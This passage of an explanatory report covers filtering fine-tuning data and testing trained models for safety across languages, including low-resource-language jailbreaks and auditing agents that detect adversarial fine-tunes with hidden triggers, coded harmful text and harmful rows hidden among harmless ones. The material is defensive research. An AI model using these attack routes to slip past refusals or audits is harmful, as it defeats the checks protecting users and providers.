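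1. For each of 18 languages, make every layer in turn 20% weaker and then 20% stronger, and count the model's safe responses to 2,000 harmful requests each time. The difference between the two counts is the layer's sensitivity in that language.
2. Add up the sensitivities over all 18 languages. The layer with the highest total becomes the shared layer. For each language, also take the two most sensitive of the remaining layers.
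3. At each chosen layer, average the model's internal activity over a reference set of safe requests and answers, and separately over a set of unsafe ones. The sets contain 800 examples of each kind per language.
4. Run each row of the file through the model and measure how similar its activity is to each average. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
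5. Combine the similarities into a score, rank the rows and remove those with the highest scores.

The score is

score = (U₁ − S₁) + (U₂ − S₂)

where U is the similarity to the unsafe average and S the similarity to the safe one. U₁ and S₁ come from the shared layer, while U₂ and S₂ are averages over the two language-specific layers. Suppose a Hindi row has similarities of 0.62 and 0.48 at the shared layer and 0.55 and 0.50 at the Hindi layers. Its score is (0.62 − 0.48) + (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. The row is closer to the unsafe examples than to the safe ones, but whether the filter removes it depends on how the other rows score.

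The provider has to repeat the layer search for each base model, but can then reuse the result for every file. The method also relies on correct language labels, because a row with the wrong label is scored at another language's layers.

### What the filter achieved

The MMSAFE team tested four models on two collections. Aya contains 204,000 general requests and answers in 65 languages. The team also used more than 200,000 examples labelled safe from Nemotron, a safety dataset in 12 languages. They trained each model on the 20% of rows with the lowest scores and compared it with a model trained on a random 20%. The table gives the number of harmful answers on three multilingual safety tests as a percentage of the number after random selection.

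| Model | LARF | MMSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.9% | 41.1% |

On average, MMSAFE led to 60.7% fewer harmful answers than random selection. It outperformed LARF, the best single-layer method, on three of the four models and roughly matched it on the fourth. The models' mathematics and programming scores stayed within about one point of the originals. The results do not seem to depend on the automatic grader, Llama Guard 3. In a sample of 4,800 answers, it counted 1,872 as harmful, and human annotators counted 1,826. However, the annotators read translations, so they could have missed some of the same harmful answers.

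The average combines two very different reductions, 39% on Aya and 82% on Nemotron, calculated from the detailed figures. Aya is closer to what most customers would upload. Nemotron may contain many refusals of harmful requests, which the filter would rank as safe and keep, so part of the improvement there could come from extra safety training. On Aya, LARF already achieved a 34% reduction, so the additional layers contributed only about five percentage points.

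These figures show that choosing rows by score is better than choosing them at random, but they don't show that the models stayed as safe as they were before training.

### Why a customer's file is a harder case

Few customers could accept a filter that keeps only a fifth of their rows. A volunteer group with 1,000 rows in Twi, for example, would be left with 200.

Li, Li and colleagues tried a milder version with LARF, removing the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 rows from sets of programming, medical and mathematical examples. Compared with removing 2,000 rows at random, this lowered violation rates by zero to six percentage points across three models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on the medical set, the rate was 55.75% instead of 56.5%. If MMSAFE behaves similarly, removing only the riskiest fifth of a file would probably leave most of the damage.

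The filter may also remove the rows a customer values most. For Llama 3, the 1,000 Alpaca rows that LARF ranked safest had answers averaging 47 tokens, about a third of the whole set's average. A model trained only on such rows could learn to answer too briefly, and mathematics and programming tests would not reveal this problem.

The ranking is less reliable between the extremes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided rows into five groups by LARF score and trained a model on each. The violation rate did not fall steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in any of six combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the riskiest group still gave a rate of 84.2% and the safest 1.1%. With Llama-2 and Dolly, however, the group ranked riskiest gave a rate of 1.3% and the middle group 15.8%.

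The team had an interest in the outcome because it was comparing LARF with its own method, which ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests. The team did not test MMSAFE, but MMSAFE scores each layer in much the same way.

### Languages without layers of their own

Twelve of the 18 languages used to find MMSAFE's layers are European. The others are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. For a row in any language outside these 18, such as Swahili or Khmer, the filter uses only the shared layer, which was selected for its importance in the 18.

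Li, Song and colleagues tested the filter with only the shared layer. It worked well in several tests with Llama 3.1 8B but was less stable with the Qwen models. MMSAFE reduced harmful answers in most languages, most clearly in Japanese, Chinese, English and Russian, but slightly increased them in a few.

The fallback also makes scores hard to compare between languages. The Hindi row in the example scored 0.19, but a Swahili row with the same similarities at the shared layer would score 0.14 because the second part of the formula is missing. A filter with a cut-off of 0.15 would remove the Hindi row and keep the Swahili one. Ranking each language separately would avoid this.

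In some languages, the shared layer may contain little useful information. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the weak refusal signals they measured in African languages arise because the models understand harmful requests but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. If so, a harmful answer and a refusal in Twi might get almost the same score.

A search for separate layers for such a language could fail for the same reason. The search identifies layers by their effect on how often the model refuses, and that effect is hard to measure in a model that rarely refuses in Tajik or Bashkir.

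A provider can test the filter in a language before relying on it. The test requires some harmful requests in that language, each with a harmful answer and a refusal written by speakers. If the filter does not consistently score the harmful answers higher than the refusals, the provider has no reason to trust its ranking of ordinary rows in that language. A filter that passes may still rank ordinary rows poorly, because they are harder to rank than openly harmful ones.

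The provider can also add refusals to the file, which does not require finding the right layers. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes adding safety examples as promising but warns that too many make a model refuse harmless requests. Good examples are also expensive to collect. Still, for a file in Twi, a modest set of refusals written by Twi speakers is probably a better choice than a filter whose accuracy in Twi is unknown. Either way, the provider would still have to test the finished model.

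## Testing the trained model in several languages

A provider can catch some of what the file scan missed by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after training and comparing the answers. It should do this in the language of the file, in English and in a few other languages the model handles well, because a model can keep refusing in English after it has stopped refusing in other languages. The result depends heavily on the grader, and automatic graders can be unreliable in the same languages as harm classifiers.

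### Before and after training

The provider sends a fixed set of requests to the original model and the trained one, with the same settings, and a person or another language model judges whether each answer is harmful. Some requests should include the system prompt from the customer's file, since some models produce harmful answers only when given the instructions they were trained with.

Testing only the trained model can wrongly suggest that the training data made it unsafe. Ivanova found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 61.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any further training. If a customer trained that model on a Yoruba file and the rate afterwards was 60%, the file would not be to blame. Measuring the effect of training therefore requires testing the model beforehand as well. Whether the model is fit for release still depends on the final rate, and at 60% it would be unsafe in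 Yoruba.

Because both models get the same n requests, the provider can count those whose result changed. If b requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one and c went the other way, then

change in violation rate = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that 15 of 300 requests got a harmful answer before training and 39 did afterwards, with 30 getting one only after training (b = 30) and 6 only before (c = 6). The violation rate rose by 8 percentage points, from 5% to 13%, with a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points.

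A model may also answer the same request differently each time. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* collected ten answers to every request and found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. With only one answer per request, some of the changes counted in b and c will be due to chance. The provider should collect several answers to each request from each model and compare the average for each request.

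The set also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. For this reason, Neuwinger and colleagues score each model on harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

### Which languages to test

Testing starts with the language of the file, in every script the customers' users are likely to type. In *Minionese*, a test in 18 languages, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that writing a request in another script changed how often models refused it, and that the effect depended on the script. They also found that safety changed sharply between the second and third of their four levels of language resources in every model they tested, so a good result in Portuguese is weak evidence that a model is safe in Twi.

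Every test should include English because models are usually most capable in it, but English alone is not enough, as shown by the larger Gemma model that Hawkins and colleagues trained on Portuguese. Testing in two or three other large languages, preferably with different scripts, can reveal damage that has spread further.

Translating an English test set is a reasonable start. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, four open models gave harmful answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. Adapting the requests to local culture lowered the rate for most models but raised it for two, so a provider should include both translated and adapted requests.

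### Three studies that disagree

How well do models refuse in low-resource languages before a customer trains them? Three studies from 2026 give very different answers.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated single harmful requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and found this mostly ineffective. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found average rates of 21.9% to 44.4% for ten widely used models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* covers 61 combinations of a commercial model and a setting for how random its answers are, 22 of which were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

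| Study | Languages besides English | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski | 4, all low-resource | Harmful answers to the best-translated requests |
| Migone | 78, all low-resource | Unsafe answers to requests the model had answered safely in English |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 9, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | Unsafe answers to all requests |

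**The measure** explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 20 in Swahili, and 12 of the requests are the same. The overall rate is 20% in both languages, but 8 of the 80 requests answered safely in English get an unsafe answer in Swahili, so Migone's method would give a rate of 10%. This method isolates harm that appears only in translation well, but it can't show that a model is weaker in English, because it leaves out all requests that got unsafe answers in English.

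Chance can also raise such a rate. A model that answers a borderline request harmfully one time in five, whatever the language, will sometimes refuse it in English and then comply in Swahili. A provider that uses this measure should run the English requests twice and count how often an unsafe answer follows a safe one. The choice of condition also affects how models rank. Migone tried three ways of conditioning on English safety, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which was used, even though no answer had changed.

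**The languages** differ even more. An average over 78 low-resource languages includes many that models handle much worse than Afrikaans or Swahili. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that the pattern was broadly the same across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a vendor's account of a similar test, reports that word order made no meaningful difference and suggests that the amount of available data matters more.

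The 22 configurations that did worse in English were all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension does not explain the gap, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed that it had failed to understand. On a second test set, 22 of 53 configurations did worse in English, this time including eight from GPT.

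**Translation quality** can raise or lower the rate. A bad translation may make a harmful request harmless, or obscure the harm so that the model fails to detect it. In the test set behind the 61-configuration study, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car" in one language. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular request was for models to handle safely in one language than in English, and bad translations mattered mainly for a few extreme results.

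Marx and Dunaiski filtered out poor translations by translating each request back into English and keeping only those that closely matched the original, which left 47 of 314 requests. DeepSeek's harmful-answer rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili therefore represent at most eight and six answers. In Migone's study, the ranking of languages by risk partly reflects where translation failed, but the differences between models remained under every control.

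In conversations of several turns, native speakers got harmful answers more often than an automated test that used machine translation for Xhosa and Zulu. The rate was about 12 percentage points higher in Xhosa, about 13 in Zulu and 15 in English. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is critical, but the English conversations needed no translation. The speakers' skill probably accounts for much of the increase, because they could adapt to the model's replies and the automated test could not.

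In English, the seven models gave harmful answers in 52.7% to 83.6% of these automated conversations, far more often than they did in response to single requests. A provider should include some conversations in its before-and-after test, because single requests alone can miss harmful behavior.

Newer models may be safer before fine-tuning. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 a perfect safety score of 1.00, both in English and across all four languages tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which means it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. Four languages are too few to establish how the newest models behave in low-resource languages, so a provider has to measure its own model's safety in the customer's language before fine-tuning.

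### When the judge is weak in the language

A judge that reads a language badly can make a safe model look dangerous or hide real damage. If t is the true violation rate, m the share of harmful answers the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly calls harmful, the measured rate is

measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose training raises the true rate from 10% to 30%, and the judge has m = 40% and f = 5%. The measured rate then rises from 10.5% to 21.5%, an increase of 11 percentage points when the true increase is 20. Comparing rates before and after training removes a constant bias, but it does not correct the size of the change.

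The judge's bias may also shift, because training on a Swahili file changes how the model writes Swahili. If its answers go from clumsy to fluent, the judge may recognise more of the harmful ones, and the measured violation rate will rise even if the true rate hasn't.

When a model gives garbled answers, a low violation rate may only mean that it did not understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, therefore also reports a comprehension rate, the share of requests the model understood. If a model understood 40 of 100 requests and gave harmful answers to 12 of those, the violation rate is 12% overall but 30% among the requests it understood. Marx and Dunaiski put nonsensical and unrelated answers in a separate category. For single requests, the language clearly affected the spread of answers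 across their three categories, but its effect on the share of harmful answers was not statistically significant.

An answer can also look like a refusal without being one. When Nawal and colleagues had models read translated web pages, 9.0% of the closed models' answers mentioned trouble with the language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a 2026 test report covering ten languages, describes answers that opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, in languages including Telugu, Malay and Swahili. A judge that checks only for the warning will count these answers as safe.

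Partial answers are sometimes so common that how they are labeled decides the result. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B clearly refused only 3.4% of harmful requests in Punjabi, while 24.6% of its answers gave partial help. A judge with only the labels "safe" and "harmful" has to assign each of those partial answers to one or the other.

Keyword lists are less reliable for detecting refusals. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) searched a model's answers to 1,001 Kazakh prompts for typical refusal phrases and found a refusal rate of 28.2%. Its developers warn that the list can mistake a polite or idiomatic Kazakh refusal for compliance. Some low refusal rates may also be desirable. The model refused only 5.5% of prompts about family, but many of these were written from the viewpoint of a young person looking for help.

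Language models can also decline to judge. Azime and colleagues tested several models as judges on 50 prompts in each of ten African languages, and up to 70% of the judgements on harmful prompts failed or were blocked. A provider that drops these cases may lose the worst answers and underestimate the violation rate. Providers should count them separately and give them to another judge or to a person.

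Translating the answers back into English lets the provider use a judge in the language where it works best, and lets reviewers who don't know the original language read them. But translation can change an answer's meaning, as it often did with Irish and Tagalog in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues. As with doubtful rows in a file, the judge should therefore grade both the original answer and its translation, and a speaker of the language should read every answer whose two grades differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

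The sample of answers that people grade to check the automatic judge has to be large enough in each language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, two people graded 300 answers and agreed with the judge on 93% to 97% of them. That agreement is good overall, but the sample had only 30 answers per language, and one disagreement among 30 is compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 17%. Native speakers graded the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the graders relied on Google Translate for languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

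Automatic judges need to be checked against human experts in widely spoken languages too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test by several governments with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The gap between automatic judges and human experts was largest in Japanese and Telugu.

### Auditing agents

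A fixed set of requests can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more flexible check. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training file, the original model and the trained one. The agent could read and summarise rows, question both models, run code and put 330 standard harmful requests to either model. It could also adapt those requests to patterns it found in the file. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

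The team tested the auditing agent on eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tunes, all made through OpenAI's service. The attacks included harmful text in coded form, a few harmful rows in a large harmless file, hidden triggers, and rows that look harmless individually. The harmless files were two sets of general instructions, a set about proteins, a set of insecure code for teaching, and a set in Kashmiri. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

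| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 23.1% |
| File and both models | 20.3% |
| File, both models and adapted requests | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The first row is closest to an ordinary before-and-after test, which would have missed four in five of these attacks. The attacks were chosen because they get past existing checks, and an openly harmful file would be easier to detect. Adapting the requests to the file made the largest difference.

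The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one high score in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if it is right, in a set of 1,000 jobs, 10 of them attacks, the agent would catch five or six attacks and wrongly flag about ten harmless jobs. A high score is therefore a good reason for a person to review the job but a weak basis for blocking it automatically.

With only the file and the two models, a single audit detected 5.6% of attacks, while a further agent that reviewed ten audits and then did its own checks detected 49.4% with no false alarms. A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and the average training job cost $120, so ten audits would add less than a tenth to the cost. A current model would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025.

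Later methods look inside the trained model, which could help where no judge reads the language well. *CANARY* (2026) compares the models' internal activity, because harmful behaviour may not appear in ordinary answers when only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) examines the changes in the weights. When 5% of the training was harmful, its score for separating harmful from harmless models was 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small trained component that makes a model describe what it has learned. In nine models trained on coded harmful text, 7% to 28% of the direct answers revealed the hidden behaviour.

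Learning a new language also changes a model's weights and internal activity. Before relying on any of these detectors, a provider should run it on harmless fine-tunes in several low-resource languages and check that it doesn't flag them as harmful.

### The harmless Kashmiri file

An honest team might face a case like the Kashmiri fine-tune. The training file had about 1,700 rows, mostly on geography, culture and people, and the agent found nothing suspicious in it. The trained model, a version of GPT-4.1, still refused harmful requests in English, German and French. In Kashmiri, it tried to answer requests about bombs, poison and drugs, but the answers were largely incoherent and contained no usable instructions. Its answers to harmless questions in Kashmiri were often incoherent too.

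In the audit that Egler and colleagues quote, the agent gave this model a risk score of 4. The model would pass at the threshold of 9, which produced the 56.2% detection rate. But the agent gave one of the real attacks only a 6, so a provider has a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold of 4 would block the Kashmiri team over a model that can hardly write a sentence in Kashmiri.

The training may not have caused the problem. The quoted audit doesn't include the original GPT-4.1's answers to the same Kashmiri requests. If that model also failed to refuse in Kashmiri, the fault lies with the provider, and rejecting the file would punish the customer for it. The agent's own Kashmiri may also have skewed the result. The request it quotes is in Latin letters, although Kashmiri is usually written in a form of Arabic script. A Kashmiri speaker should write the requests for both models and read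 their answers.

If the trained model answers requests that the original model refused, the provider still has to check whether the answers could help anyone do harm. Incoherent answers are weak grounds for blocking a model, but the model may still be unsafe. The team presumably wants a model that writes good Kashmiri, and training on its next file may improve the model's Kashmiri. The missing refusals would then matter much more, so the provider should test every new version, even if an earlier one passed.

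The agent recommended retraining the model or adding safety filters for Kashmiri. A filter would need a harm classifier that works in Kashmiri. Retraining with refusals written by Kashmiri speakers is more promising, but the provider has to check the result in each language. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone sometimes failed to improve models' behaviour in Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly worked less well than other remedies. Given these results, a provider cannot assume that English refusals will repair a model in Kashmiri.

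The provider should also give the team the violation rates before and after training and some of the failed answers, so the team can see what to fix.
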